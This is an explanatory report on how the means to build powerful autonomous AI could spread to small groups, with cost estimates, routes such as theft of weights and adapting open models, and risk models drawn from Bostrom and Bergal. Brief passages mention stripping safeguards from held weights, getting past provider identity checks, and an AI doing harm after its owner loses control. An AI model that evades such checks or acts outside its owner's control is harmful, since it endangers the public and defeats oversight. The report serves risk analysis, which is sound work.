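# How the means to build powerful AI could spread to small groups, legally and through black markets, and what risks follow

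## What does it take to build a powerful autonomous AI, and who can do it now?

A frontier model is one of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given date. As of late 2026, a few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build frontier models. These models write software, answer questions in ordinary language and, increasingly, work through long tasks on a computer with little supervision.

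Some writers on AI safety argue that this ability will proliferate, spreading legally or illegally to many more actors. They expect that the money, hardware and knowledge that now limit frontier AI to a few actors will stop being much of a barrier, and that a small group could then run such systems for its own ends. A small group here means an individual, gang, sect, private company or similar body without the resources of a state or a leading AI laboratory. How plausible this is depends first on what the barrier consists of.

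### The ingredients

An AI model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Developers start with random weights and have a computer adjust them repeatedly until the model does well on its training data.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists three technical inputs to AI development: data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". Developers also need people with the skill to combine the three. The data are mostly text, code and images from the internet, along with material that people write or grade for training. The algorithms determine the model's structure and how it is trained. Compute comes from thousands of specialised chips in one data centre, which are wired together to act as a single machine and use a great deal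 of electricity.

Some of these things are much easier to withhold than others. Data, algorithms and trained models are information, so anyone who has them can give away a copy and keep their own. Chips are physical objects, and a handful of firms dominate several key steps in making them, as Sastry and colleagues point out. Skilled people fall in between, because they can't be copied but they do change jobs and publish their work. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, came from researchers who used about as much data and compute as their predecessors had, then described it in an open paper.

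The finished weights are the most expensive item on the list, because their cost includes all the chips, power and salaries used to produce them, but they are a computer file.

### Training a model and running it

The usual unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Training compute is the number of these operations used to create a model, and inference compute is the number used to run it afterwards.

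By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about 6 FLOP per weight for every token (a word or fragment of a word) in the training data, and running it takes about 2 FLOP per weight for each token it reads or writes. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while generating one token takes about 2 × 10¹¹. The owner would have to generate about 30 trillion tokens to use as much compute as training did.

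This comparison is simplified. Many models use only part of their weights for each token, and models that "reason" at length before answering use a lot of tokens. A large model also has to fit into the memory of the chips that run it, which for the biggest models means expensive servers. Even so, running a model costs far less than training one, so someone who gets hold of finished weights avoids most of the cost.

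### How big the frontier is now

The research organisation Epoch AI tracks large data centres through satellite images, permits and company disclosures. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first as of November, with about 1,037 megawatts of capacity for its computing hardware. Colossus 2 follows with about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene has about 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI expects about four in five of its capacity estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

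Such sites cost tens of billions of dollars to build, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026) reports that the largest go from empty land to operation in under two years. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI measures capacity in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip, and puts the record at 100,000 in September 2024 and 300,000 in June 2025. If the pace held, the record was about 1.6 million H100 equivalents in November 2026.

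Leading developers rarely disclose how much compute they used to train a particular model, so it has to be estimated. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at its peak. At 40% of that peak, 100,000 H100s would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, that compute would cost about $430 million. Over the same period, 1.6 million H100 equivalents would perform about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP for about $7 billion, though newer chips do the same work more cheaply. This larger compute total is closer to a ceiling for one site than to the size of any actual run, because a data centre can divide its chips among many jobs and customers. Neither cost estimate includes staff, data, or the experiments before the final run.

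The companies that pay for all this are among the richest in the world. Quartz (2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent $413 billion on capital expenditures in 2025, up from $224 billion the year before, and are projected to spend $600 billion to $700 billion in 2026. Not all of that money goes to AI chips, but no small group comes close to spending that much.

### Four ways to get a powerful model

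Training at the frontier is only one way in, and for a small group it is the least likely one.

| Route | What it takes | Control it gives | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a model from scratch | For a frontier model, a cluster of 100,000 chips or more, power to match, data, an expert team and months of work | Complete: the group chooses what the model learns and holds the weights | Chip sellers, data-centre owners, power companies and governments during the run; afterwards, only someone who can reach the hardware |
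| Adapt an existing model | An open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download), far fewer chips, training examples and some competent engineers | Wide control over behaviour, including safeguards; the original model largely sets the level of ability | A cloud company, if the group rents its chips; the publisher cannot recall the file |
| Obtain finished weights | The file, by download, purchase, leak or theft, and servers large enough to run it | Full control over use, copying and changes, but not the means to build a successor | Whoever supplies the servers or the power; the developer has no switch |
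| Use someone else's hosted model | An account and a fee per token | Only what the provider permits, and the provider can monitor use | The provider, at any time |

These routes overlap. A group that adapts a model usually has to obtain its weights first, and a group that has weights but no servers has to rent computing power, which gives a cloud company some influence over what the group can do. Even major AI developers can depend on another company's hardware. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, a data centre owned by SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

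Renting access to a hosted model is the cheapest way to get the newest capabilities. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup of vendors' own announcements, lists both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Outsiders cannot download either model. Customers get to use a model that cost vastly more to train than they will ever pay, while the provider keeps the weights and logs and can cut off access.

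### What "autonomous" means, and how to measure it

In this report, an autonomous AI is one that pursues a goal through many steps, over hours or longer, without a person directing each step. It is usually an agent, meaning a model inside a program that lets it run commands, look at the results and try again. An AI doesn't need to be conscious to be autonomous in this sense, and a system with no experiences could still carry out a long fraud.

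The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent on the same tasks and fits a curve in which the log-odds of success fall as the tasks get longer:

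log-odds of success = a − b × log(human time)

An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a human. In the 2025 paper, the horizon was around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, and the horizon of the most advanced models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

By May 2026, the models had more or less exceeded the range the test could measure. METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has since carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to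 measure".

A 16-hour horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, measured by how long they take people. It is often misread as how long an agent can be left alone, but agents usually work several times faster than people. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR compares the human times to those of a new hire or freelance contractor, because someone who already knew the project would be quicker.

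Time horizon estimates are also less certain than a single figure suggests. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The estimated rate of improvement therefore looks fairly reliable, but the horizons themselves are much less certain.

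Results on real work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents, working alone, succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. Success depended heavily on the kind of work, with rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch AI's standard for its employees.

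In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from data of this kind that METR's chart is badly misleading about real work and that the gap between the two is growing. He is probably right that nobody should read a 16-hour horizon as two days of a professional's job. The OpenAI figures are less reassuring, though, because success on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months.

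The gap seems to come largely from judgement. In one of the open-ended tasks in METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models do better where a computer can check the answer, as in much of coding and mathematics.

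This matters for small groups because they may have no expert to notice a bad result. An agent that fails half the time is still useful to a laboratory whose researchers can spot the failures. A group without that expertise would do best with goals where success is obvious, such as getting into a computer system, and where a failed attempt does little to set it back. Even then, trying again would help with only some tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that an agent built on GPT-5, a 2025 model, always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

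### Who can afford what

Among small actors, only a billionaire could possibly afford to train a large model. $1 billion would not build one of the largest data centres, but on the rough arithmetic above it would rent a cluster as large as the September 2024 record-holder for 90 days. Finding a company willing to rent out 100,000 chips and persuading experts to join would be harder. The project would also be difficult to hide, since Sastry and colleagues count detectability among the main features of large-scale compute. Musk did reach the frontier, but by founding a company with outside investors and a large staff, which is now a leading laboratory rather than a small group.

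For a mid-sized company, adapting an open-weight model and buying servers to run it are ordinary engineering projects. Heavy use of hosted agents is more expensive than it looks from the price list. At list prices, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, and the top tenth used $23,000 or more. Over 250 working days, the median comes to $600,000 per person. A firm could pay that for a few key staff, but probably not for everyone.

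A hobbyist can call the same hosted models, but much less often. Someone who spends $100 a month would need two years to use as much as that median researcher uses in a day. Hobbyists can also download and modify the smaller open-weight models, which run on hardware an individual can own.

Criminal organisations are harder to place because lack of money is often not their main obstacle. A rich one might have the budget of a mid-sized company or more, but it cannot openly sign a contract for a data centre or let a supplier look into its business. It is therefore more likely to download or steal models, or to use hosted ones through accounts under false names. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and TecAdmin lists both at $8 and $40. Anthropic sells Mythos mainly to organisations that pass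 its verification programmes, so the obstacle for a gang is the identity check rather than the price.

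## Why would it be dangerous if many people could build such systems?

If powerful AI became cheap enough for thousands of small groups to own, nearly all of them would use it for ordinary purposes. The worry is about the exceptions, and it rests on four premises:

1. Some technology makes it possible to do harm on a mass scale.
2. It becomes cheap and easy enough for many people to have.
3. A few of those people are malicious or careless enough to cause the harm.
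4. Nobody can reliably stop all of them.

If all four hold, a catastrophe becomes likely even though almost everyone behaves well. People made this argument long before today's AI existed, mostly about other technologies.

### Knowledge as the only ingredient

The computer scientist Bill Joy (2000) warned in the Wired article *Why the future doesn't need us* that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) might make humans an endangered species. He worried most that individuals and small groups would be able to misuse these technologies, because they would need only knowledge, not large facilities or rare raw materials. He called this danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

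Training a frontier model takes a huge data centre, but the finished weights are just data that can be copied. The essay *AI and Cheap Weapons* argues that a lack of expertise is the main thing keeping small groups from biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and that a good enough AI could provide that expertise. AI would help much less with nuclear weapons, because enriching uranium is expensive even with excellent advice.

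The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky joked about the premise of falling cost with his "Moore's law of mad science". Moore's law describes the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. In Yudkowsky's version, as Futurist Speaker's *Is Moore's Law for Mad Science Inevitable?* quotes it, the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months.

Nobody has measured such a rate, and IQ isn't the main barrier to building AI, but taking the joke literally shows why a slow fall in the threshold could matter. About 0.13% of people have an IQ above 145, and about 2.3% have one above 130. At one point every 18 months, the threshold would fall from 145 to 130 in 22.5 years, and about 17 times as many people would be above it. A fall in the cost of building AI would have a similar effect, since far more people can spend $100,000 than $1 billion.

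In a draft chapter for a book on global catastrophic risks, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that few people would deliberately destroy the world. He was more worried that someone would do it by mistake.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in much more detail in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck rather than care, and it can't put a ball back once it has drawn it.

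Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Making a bomb from this idea turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines a world where making one required only a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass.

Szilard would want to keep the discovery secret, but to persuade other physicists to stop publishing he would have to tell them why, which would spread the secret. If the government banned nuclear physics, the excluded physicists would wonder what the danger was, and some would work it out. Scientists in other countries would make the discovery independently. No one could remove glass, metal and batteries from the world. Even in Bostrom's optimistic version of the scenario, many cities are destroyed.

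The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States can't reliably prevent individuals and small groups from doing things that are highly illegal.
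- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when states' vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

"Devastation" here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population (now over a billion people), or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false.

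Bostrom describes several kinds of vulnerability. The kind illustrated by "easy nukes" matters most for small groups, and it depends on both how easy an attack is and how much damage it does. If five semi-skilled people had to work for a year to make one bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons, terrorism would become more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive. If those five people could instead make a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, Bostrom expects that civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years.

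If cheap autonomous systems mainly lead to more fraud and hacking, their spread could do a lot of harm but still fall far short of devastation in Bostrom's sense. The hypothesis applies to AI only if these systems can help a small group do something like cause a pandemic, or if a system can do comparable damage by itself after its owner loses control of it.

### Bergal's conditions

Bostrom's paper is mostly about technology in general. Asya Bergal (2020), in *AGI in a vulnerable world*, applied the idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. She worries about scenarios in which very many people can build dangerous AGI before anyone can build a safe one. She lists four conditions that would make this likely. As of late 2026, some appear to be met much more fully than others.

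Safe AGI is probably considerably harder to build than unsafe AGI, because safeguards take extra work and anyone who holds the weights can try to remove them. But today's safeguards mainly stop users from getting dangerous help. Keeping an AGI from doing harm on its own initiative is a different problem, and its difficulty is untested because no AGI exists yet.

Software doesn't seem to limit progress at the frontier more than compute does, since the largest technology companies wouldn't be spending so much on data centres if a clever program could replace the chips. Software is closer to being the greater limit for someone trying to reproduce an older capability, because better algorithms reduce the compute required.

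**Compute available to individuals grows quickly, and unsafe AGI is a more straightforward extension of existing techniques than safe AGI.** The first claim is only partly true. A billionaire could in principle rent a cluster as large as the largest of 2024, but the largest cluster is now perhaps sixteen times that size, so individuals can get more compute than before and still fall further behind the biggest clusters. The second claim is plausible, but it will remain a guess until someone builds either kind of AGI.

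**Organisations are bad at keeping software secret for long**, though the record is mixed. When Bergal wrote, machine learning had strong norms of openness, and she worried that companies would keep publishing because secrecy makes it harder to recruit. Some companies still publish weights, but the leading ones now rarely reveal even how much compute they used. Bergal also doubted that large organisations could keep their software from a determined and well-funded thief.

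The compute condition gives less protection than it seems to, because Bergal's scenarios are about *building* AGI, and a group that copies finished weights skips that step. One successful theft, or one decision to publish the weights, would largely remove the need for the compute to build AGI.

### The arithmetic of many actors

Suppose each of N actors has a probability p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and their chances are independent. One actor gets through the year without a catastrophe with probability 1 − p, and all of them do with probability (1 − p)^N. So the chance of at least one catastrophe is

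yearly risk = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With p at 0.1%, the results are:

| Number of actors | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |

Ten years with 100 actors carry the same risk as one year with 1,000, because the risk depends only on the number of actor-years. Yudkowsky makes a related point about time. Even people who didn't age would eventually die in an accident, and to live a million years they would have to reduce their yearly risk to almost nothing. He thinks the same is true of humanity and its largest risks.

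To keep the total yearly risk at 1% with 1,000 actors, each actor's yearly risk would have to be about 1 in 100,000. So each actor's risk has to fall in proportion as the number of actors grows.

The 0.1% figure is only an illustration, and nobody knows the real one. The formula also depends on some assumptions that are probably false.

The actors' chances aren't independent, because the biggest unknown, whether these systems can cause a catastrophe at all, is the same for everyone. Suppose there's a 90% chance that they can't and a 10% chance that they can, in which case each actor has a 1% chance of causing one each year. The average for each actor is still 0.1%, but with 1,000 actors the yearly risk is about 10% instead of 63%, because there's a 90% chance that nothing would happen however many actors there were. With 10 actors the risk stays at about 1%. Because of this shared uncertainty,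 the largest numbers in the table are much too high, although a 10% yearly chance of catastrophe would still be terrible.

Actors can also imitate one another. Bostrom expects that after one attack with an easy-to-make nuclear weapon, the idea would occur to people everywhere. Imitation would barely affect the chance of a first catastrophe, but it would make a second more likely. A first catastrophe could also lead governments to crack down, which would make a second less likely.

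The actors also differ in what they can do. If 10 leading laboratories each had a 0.1% yearly chance and 990 weaker groups each had a 0.001% chance, the total would be about 2%. When the individual chances are small, the total is close to their sum, so one reckless group with a 5% yearly chance adds as much risk as about 50 of the leading laboratories. It is hard to say whether newcomers would be more like the weaker groups or the reckless one. A small group would usually have an older model and less hardware than a leading laboratory, but it might also have no safety staff and nobody watching it.

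Finally, p will change. More capable systems would raise it, while better defences and better ways of controlling AI would lower it. If 100 actors each started at 0.1% and that chance halved every year, the total risk over all future years would be about 18%. If the number of actors also doubled every year, the two changes would cancel out and the risk would stay at 9.5% a year. The long-run risk therefore depends largely on whether dangerous AI spreads faster than the world gets better at handling it.

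### Careless actors and the unilateralist's curse

So far p has covered malice and carelessness alike. They work differently, and carelessness may be the larger part.

Bostrom calls one form of carelessness the "unilateralist's curse". It arises when several actors share the same goals, any of them can take some step alone, and each must judge whether the step is wise. They have different evidence and make different mistakes, so the one who most overrates the step goes ahead, and the others' caution doesn't prevent it.

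Suppose ten laboratories could each publish the weights of a dangerous model, and publishing would do more harm than good, with a true value of −1 on some scale. Each laboratory estimates this value with an independent random error (normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1) and publishes if its estimate is above zero. A single laboratory has a 16% chance of wrongly publishing, but the chance that at least one of the ten does is 82%. One release is enough to cause the harm, because nobody can recall the file. If the ten averaged their estimates and decided together, the chance of wrongly publishing would be under 0.1%.

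With enough actors, even a terrible idea can become likely to go ahead. If the true value were −3, only about one laboratory in 740 would misjudge it badly enough to publish, but the chance that at least one of 1,000 laboratories would do so is 74%. Researchers read the same papers and talk to each other, so their errors would overlap and the true effect is probably weaker.

People can publish dangerous information on principle, without meaning any harm. Bostrom cites the American magazine The Progressive, which published secrets about the hydrogen bomb in the late 1970s despite a legal challenge from the US Department of Energy. Howard Morland, who wrote the article, believed that secrecy itself was helping to keep nuclear weapons in production.

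The same thing can happen when someone decides whether to run a powerful autonomous system. Yudkowsky points out that a builder who realizes they don't know how to make an AI safe can stop, so their ignorance isn't deadly. The danger comes from builders who wrongly believe their system is safe. The more people can build such systems, the more likely it is that at least one of them will make this mistake.

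### Objections

Hardly anyone wants mass destruction, which is one reason to doubt the danger. Bostrom agrees that few people want it, and thinks far fewer would use a nuclear weapon than would take part in malicious hacking. But he finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the "apocalyptic residual", his term for people who would cause such destruction if they could.

Even if exactly one person in a million would plan an attack, the objection is good while few people have the technology. A random group of 1,000 people would have only a 0.1% chance of including such a person, compared with 63% for a group of a million. But the people who get hold of dangerous AI won't be a random sample, because someone planning an attack has more reason than most to look for it. The objection also doesn't address careless actors, who could cause harm even when there are only a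 few dozen builders.

Bostrom doubts that reducing the number of people with such motives would help much. Nobody knows whether devastating civilisation with some future technology would take one willing person or thousands, and he treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Halving the number of willing people helps only if the number required lies between the new total and the old one. A factor of two is about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so if the plausible range covers three to six orders, halving the number reduces the risk by 5% to 10%, which is also Bostrom's estimate.

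Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which sceptics can also cite as evidence that people with the means to do great harm rarely use them. But only nine states have nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knows no private group ever has, so this history is weak evidence of what thousands of private owners would do. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts an earlier step in the argument, that technology is moving towards "easy nukes" at all.

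In response, *AI and Cheap Weapons* cites Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that had plenty of money but failed to make working biological weapons. The essay attributes this failure to a lack of expertise. One cult is weak evidence for a general rule. Some of the missing expertise may also have been practical laboratory skill, and it isn't clear how much of that an AI could supply through advice.

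A more hopeful objection is that large organisations will have the most capable AI first and could use it to prepare defences before small groups catch up. Bostrom similarly recommends speeding up protective technologies in general and slowing down dangerous ones. Bergal considers the possibility that safe AGI comes first but can't protect people from the unsafe AGI that follows. An early lead is likely to help more against hacking than against a pandemic. A software fix can spread as quickly as the attack it prevents, provided people install it, whereas protecting people from a new pathogen requires making and delivering vaccines or masks.

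The last objection is that keeping the number of builders small, the obvious remedy if many are dangerous, would give those few a great deal of power. Bostrom admits that stronger surveillance and global governance could protect despots and create a single point of failure, and he says his paper leaves most of these drawbacks aside. Hanson also warns against relying too much on governance.

Having few actors doesn't guarantee that they will be careful, either. Bostrom notes that a race could force a leading developer to choose between launching an AI before it is safe and losing its lead to a less careful rival. In the simple model above, 10 actors are as dangerous as 1,000 only if each of the 10 is 95 times as likely to cause a catastrophe each year (9.5% instead of 0.1%), which is a reason to prefer fewer builders. But the model doesn't account for how severe each catastrophe is, and a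 seizure of power by one of 10 actors might be harder to recover from than an attack by one of 1,000.

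## Why does a given AI capability get cheaper, and how fast?

The number of groups that can build a dangerous AI depends largely on how fast the cost of building one falls, and for earlier systems it fell very fast. In 2017, it cost over $1,000 to train a program to classify photographs in ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93% accuracy. In 2021, it cost $5. Training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of rented computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

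In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) use these cases to explain who gets a new capability first and who gets it later.

### Why large spenders arrive first and others follow

A developer turns money into a trained model in two steps. The money buys a number of operations, which depends on how fast and how cheap the chips are. Those operations then produce some level of performance, which depends on how good the algorithms are. If i is the money spent on training compute and p is performance, then

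p = f_a(f_h(i))

where f_h stands for the price-performance of hardware and f_a for the efficiency of algorithms. Pilz and colleagues call the combination "compute efficiency". Both parts improve over time, which has two effects:

- **Access effect:** a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can reach it.
- **Performance effect:** a given budget buys more performance, so those who could already afford the old level move ahead.

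Suppose compute efficiency improves tenfold every year, a leading laboratory spends $1 billion on a model, and a small company has $10 million. In two years the company's $10 million will achieve as much as $1 billion does now, so it can match the laboratory's current model. But the laboratory's next $1 billion will also achieve a hundred times as much as it does now, so the company will still be two years behind.

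In practice, the leaders' budgets also grow. If the laboratory triples its spending every year and the company doesn't, the company matches this year's model 2 years after it appears, next year's after about 2.5 years, and the following year's after about 3. Capabilities keep spreading, but each new one takes longer to spread.

This is why Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities to appear first in the models of the largest spenders and only later in those of smaller developers. They mention several things that could change this pattern. Some tasks have a performance ceiling, near which a bigger budget gives little advantage. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s. Leading developers can also keep their best algorithms secret, which slows everyone else down, or publish their models' weights, which lets everyone else skip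 the cost of training.

The model also can't predict when a particular danger will arise. Performance, meaning how well a language model predicts text, improves smoothly, but the practical abilities that come with it can appear abruptly.

### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

The usual measure is how much less training compute it takes each year to reach the same level of ability. If that requirement falls by a factor of 3 each year, a result that takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today will take 3 × 10²⁴ next year. The data are poor because leading developers rarely disclose their training compute, and benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) soon become so easy that they no longer distinguish between new models.

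The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others. It finds that from 2012 to 2023 algorithms improved by a factor of about 3 a year for pre-training, the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by someone who worked on the paper, now gives that estimate a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 64. The essay also concedes a serious criticism of the paper. It wrongly assumed that all laboratories had equally good algorithms at any given date, and Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

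Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with the problem of outgrown benchmarks by combining 38 of them. They gave each AI model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and assumed that

score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0% to 100%, and α sets how steeply scores rise on that benchmark. They fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models. An old model and a new one then have a place on the same scale even if they never took the same test.

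The next step was to relate capability to training compute F:

C = k log F + b

Here k is how much capability increases with extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. Estimating k requires a family of models that share the same algorithms and data but differ in compute. Ho and colleagues had only three such families, all from Meta's LLaMA series, with four models in each. With the average k of 0.168, b rose by 0.297 a year at the frontier, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

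The estimate of 6 depends heavily on which models are used. The LLaMA 2 models alone give a factor of 4, and the LLaMA 3.1 models give 20. A lower k means that extra compute helps less, which raises the estimate of how much progress came from better algorithms. With statistical error included, the range is from 1 (no progress) to 50.

### Catching up is faster than leading

A small group needs to know how soon it could repeat what a leader has already done, rather than how fast the frontier is improving. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tried to measure this directly. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher identified the models that had set a new record for reaching that score with the least compute. A line through those models shows how fast the compute requirement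 fell between 2023 and 2025.

The results ranged from a factor of 2 a year at one score to almost 30,000 at another. The median was 16, and a weighted average came to nearly 60. Scher's best guess is 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. As a check, Scher compared two Chinese models, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The second came out about seven and a half months after the first, used about a tenth of the training compute and performed better. That works out to a factor of roughly 40 a year, though it rests on a single pair of models.

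Catching up is probably faster than leading, because followers know that the result is possible and often roughly how the leader got it. They can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another model, called the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's ability and took 3% of the compute. Somebody has to train the teacher first, though. If leaders found a way to stop others from training on their models' outputs, catching up would probably slow down, and past rates would be a poor guide to future ones.

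Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, one of Ho's co-authors, objected that a reliable method shouldn't give such widely scattered answers. He suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were driving the result. Scher removed both, and the median stayed at 16 while the average fell from 57 to 44, so Shah dropped that point. Shah also objected that developers tune newer models more closely to the benchmarks, and that "reasoning" models need less training because they use more compute for every answer, and these objections still seem right.

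Even so, Shah agreed that a factor of 3 is too low for catching up. Scher's forecasts for the following year implied a factor of 20, and Shah's implied about 13.

Epoch AI's essay estimates a factor of 10 a year for all training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, though its author says the number might change from one day to the next. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three lower figures of about 3 or 4 a year: the 2024 estimate, a guess by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and one from *The Price of Progress* by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025). The last is for the price of running finished models, so its agreement with the training estimates may be a coincidence.

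### Chips get cheaper, but rents went up in 2026

Better chips also make a given AI capability cheaper. Epoch AI finds that since 2023 the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year, after inflation, which means performance per dollar doubles about every 21 months. The gains come in spurts, as buyers move to each new generation of chips. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but is roughly 200 times as powerful, which Epoch AI counts as 37 times the performance per dollar.

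A small group is more likely to rent chips than to buy them, and rents rose in 2026. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), a Russian article, cites a Silicon Data figure of just under $2 an hour to rent an H100 in January. By mid-October, the price in actual transactions was $2.74 and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that rent for the newer H200 rose more steeply, by 160% from January. Renting 100,000 H100s for 90 days would cost about $590 million at $2.74 an hour, compared with about $430 million at $2.

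Better algorithms may add to the demand for old chips. The Russian article suggests that more efficient models get more work out of each chip, which makes even old ones worth renting. If so, some of what a small group gains from better algorithms goes to chip owners in higher rents.

### From $100 million to $1 million

Suppose the compute for a certain capability costs $100 million today and the requirement falls by a factor of g every year. The cost reaches $1 million after

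t = ln(100) / ln(g) years

| Basis for the rate | g | Years, better algorithms alone | Years, with 49% more performance per dollar too |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2024 paper | 3 | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| Epoch AI's essay | 10 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Scher, median | 16 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Scher, weighted average | 60 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

The highest rate is 20 times the lowest, but the waiting times differ only by a factor of about four because the formula uses the logarithm of g, so the disagreement matters less than it first appears to. If g were only 2, the bottom of Epoch AI's interval and of Scher's, reaching $1 million would take 6.6 years. Reaching $100,000 takes 1.5 times as long as reaching $1 million, and reaching $10,000 takes twice as long. Because a given capability needs less and less training compute, a law that applies only above a fixed amount of compute will miss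 increasingly capable models.

The calculation covers only the compute for one successful training run. A real project also has to pay for staff, data, failed runs, and experiments before the final run. If staff and data cost a follower $5 million and that cost never fell, the project would still cost $6 million when the cost of compute reached $1 million.

Data could be a large part of the cost. According to Epoch AI's essay, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on it, including on simulated tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for success. None of the estimates of g fully accounts for reinforcement learning, because developers publish so little about it, and Scher's figures mostly leave out the compute it uses. A follower could avoid some of the spending on data by copying a leader's outputs, but probably not all of it.

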